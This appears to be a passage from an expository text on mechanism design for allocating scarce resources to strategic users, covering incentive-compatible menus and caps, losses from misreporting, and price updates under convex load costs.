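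Some planners cannot charge users. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the nonprofit GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks and relied on health facilities to report their own needs. In *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026) model a planner who visits users one after another with a fixed stock. Each user reports its demand once, and the planner immediately decides how much to give that user, knowing only the distribution of later demands. The planner wants to avoid a low fill rate, the fraction of demand met, for any user.

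These users' payoffs do not depend on later rounds. A user that exaggerates leaves less stock for those the planner has yet to visit, and is penalized only if it receives more than it needs. Each excess unit lowers its payoff by α, while each needed unit raises it by 1.

Salamat and colleagues show that every deterministic rule that makes truth-telling optimal works like a menu. The planner fixes a set of possible amounts, and each user receives the one that best suits its reported demand. The simplest menu is a cap, under which users get what they request up to a limit. With two users, a cap is optimal if α is low enough, but a gap in the menu can help when α is high. In one example with α = 10, the best cap is 0.169 and scores about 0.35 on the planner's objective. A menu that offers any amount up to 0.071, or exactly 0.176, scores about 0.37. Users choose 0.176 only if they need more than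 about 0.167, because otherwise the excess would hurt them too much.

Their numerical study compares three benchmarks in 1,440 scenarios with three users:

- the first-best, in which the planner uses the best rule for truthful users and they are truthful,
- the naive first-best, in which the planner uses that same rule but users report strategically, and
- the best incentive-compatible rule.

The gap between the first two is the loss from ignoring strategic behaviour. It is largest when the resource is moderately scarce, averaging 36.4% when the stock is 40% of expected demand and 34.0% when it is 60%. The gap is smaller when there is very little stock, because even a high report gets a user little, and when there is plenty, because users already get what they need.

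The best incentive-compatible rule recovers part of this loss. With α = 0.1, it improves on the naive outcome by an average of 12.0% when demand varies little and 7.9% when demand varies a lot; raising α to 5 increases the latter gain to 8.5%. These gains are averages over all stock levels, while the 36.4% applies to a single level, so dividing them by it would not give the share recovered at that level.

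### When the cost depends on the current load

Both models limit total use over time, but a convex cost of the current load also depends on when the use occurs. In the two-round example, all three rows use the same amount of a long-term budget. But if each round cost X²/2, the truthful loads of 8 and 6 would cost 50 in total, while the equilibrium loads of 2 and 12 would cost 74. The surplus would fall from 65 with truthful reports to 29 in equilibrium.

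A planner who knows this cost and collects reports before allocating does not need to learn a price. The planner can solve each round separately and charge externality payments, so reports don't affect later rounds. Users again have an incentive to influence future prices if the planner has to announce a price in advance and bases it on past loads.

*Regularized Online Allocation Problems* (Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni, 2020) connects the two kinds of problem. It assumes truthful requests and adds to the planner's objective a concave function of average use, which can represent a convex cost. The target then varies with the price. It is the load at which marginal cost equals the current price, unless a hard limit binds first. In the standard example, with κ = 1, the target equals the price. Starting at 6 with η = 1/2, the price goes to 7, 6.5 and 6.75, approaching the optimal 6.67. This update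 is the same as moving the announced price halfway towards the latest marginal cost each round.

A user can still gain by lying under this rule, but less. If user 1 lies only in the first round and values all rounds equally, its best lie is to underreport by 1.33 instead of 2, and its total gain is 0.59 instead of 1.5. A lower price in the second round now leads to a higher price in the third, which offsets part of the gain.

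Dai and colleagues' result on near-truthful reporting holds however the planner updates prices between epochs, so their combination of payments, frozen prices and random tests is a natural starting point for a convex cost. Their regret bounds do not apply here because they rely on fixed budgets. Freezing a wrong price can also waste a lot of surplus when marginal cost rises. The posted price of 5 considered earlier would lose a quarter of the optimal surplus in every round until the next update.

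A cap also makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy in the standard example, even without payments, because each user's value peaks at θ units. If each θ is 8 or 12 with equal probability, the best cap is 3.33 units and the average surplus is 33.33, compared with 36 at the optimum. Both types of user want more than 3.33 units, so everyone receives the same amount and the planner learns nothing useful from the reports.
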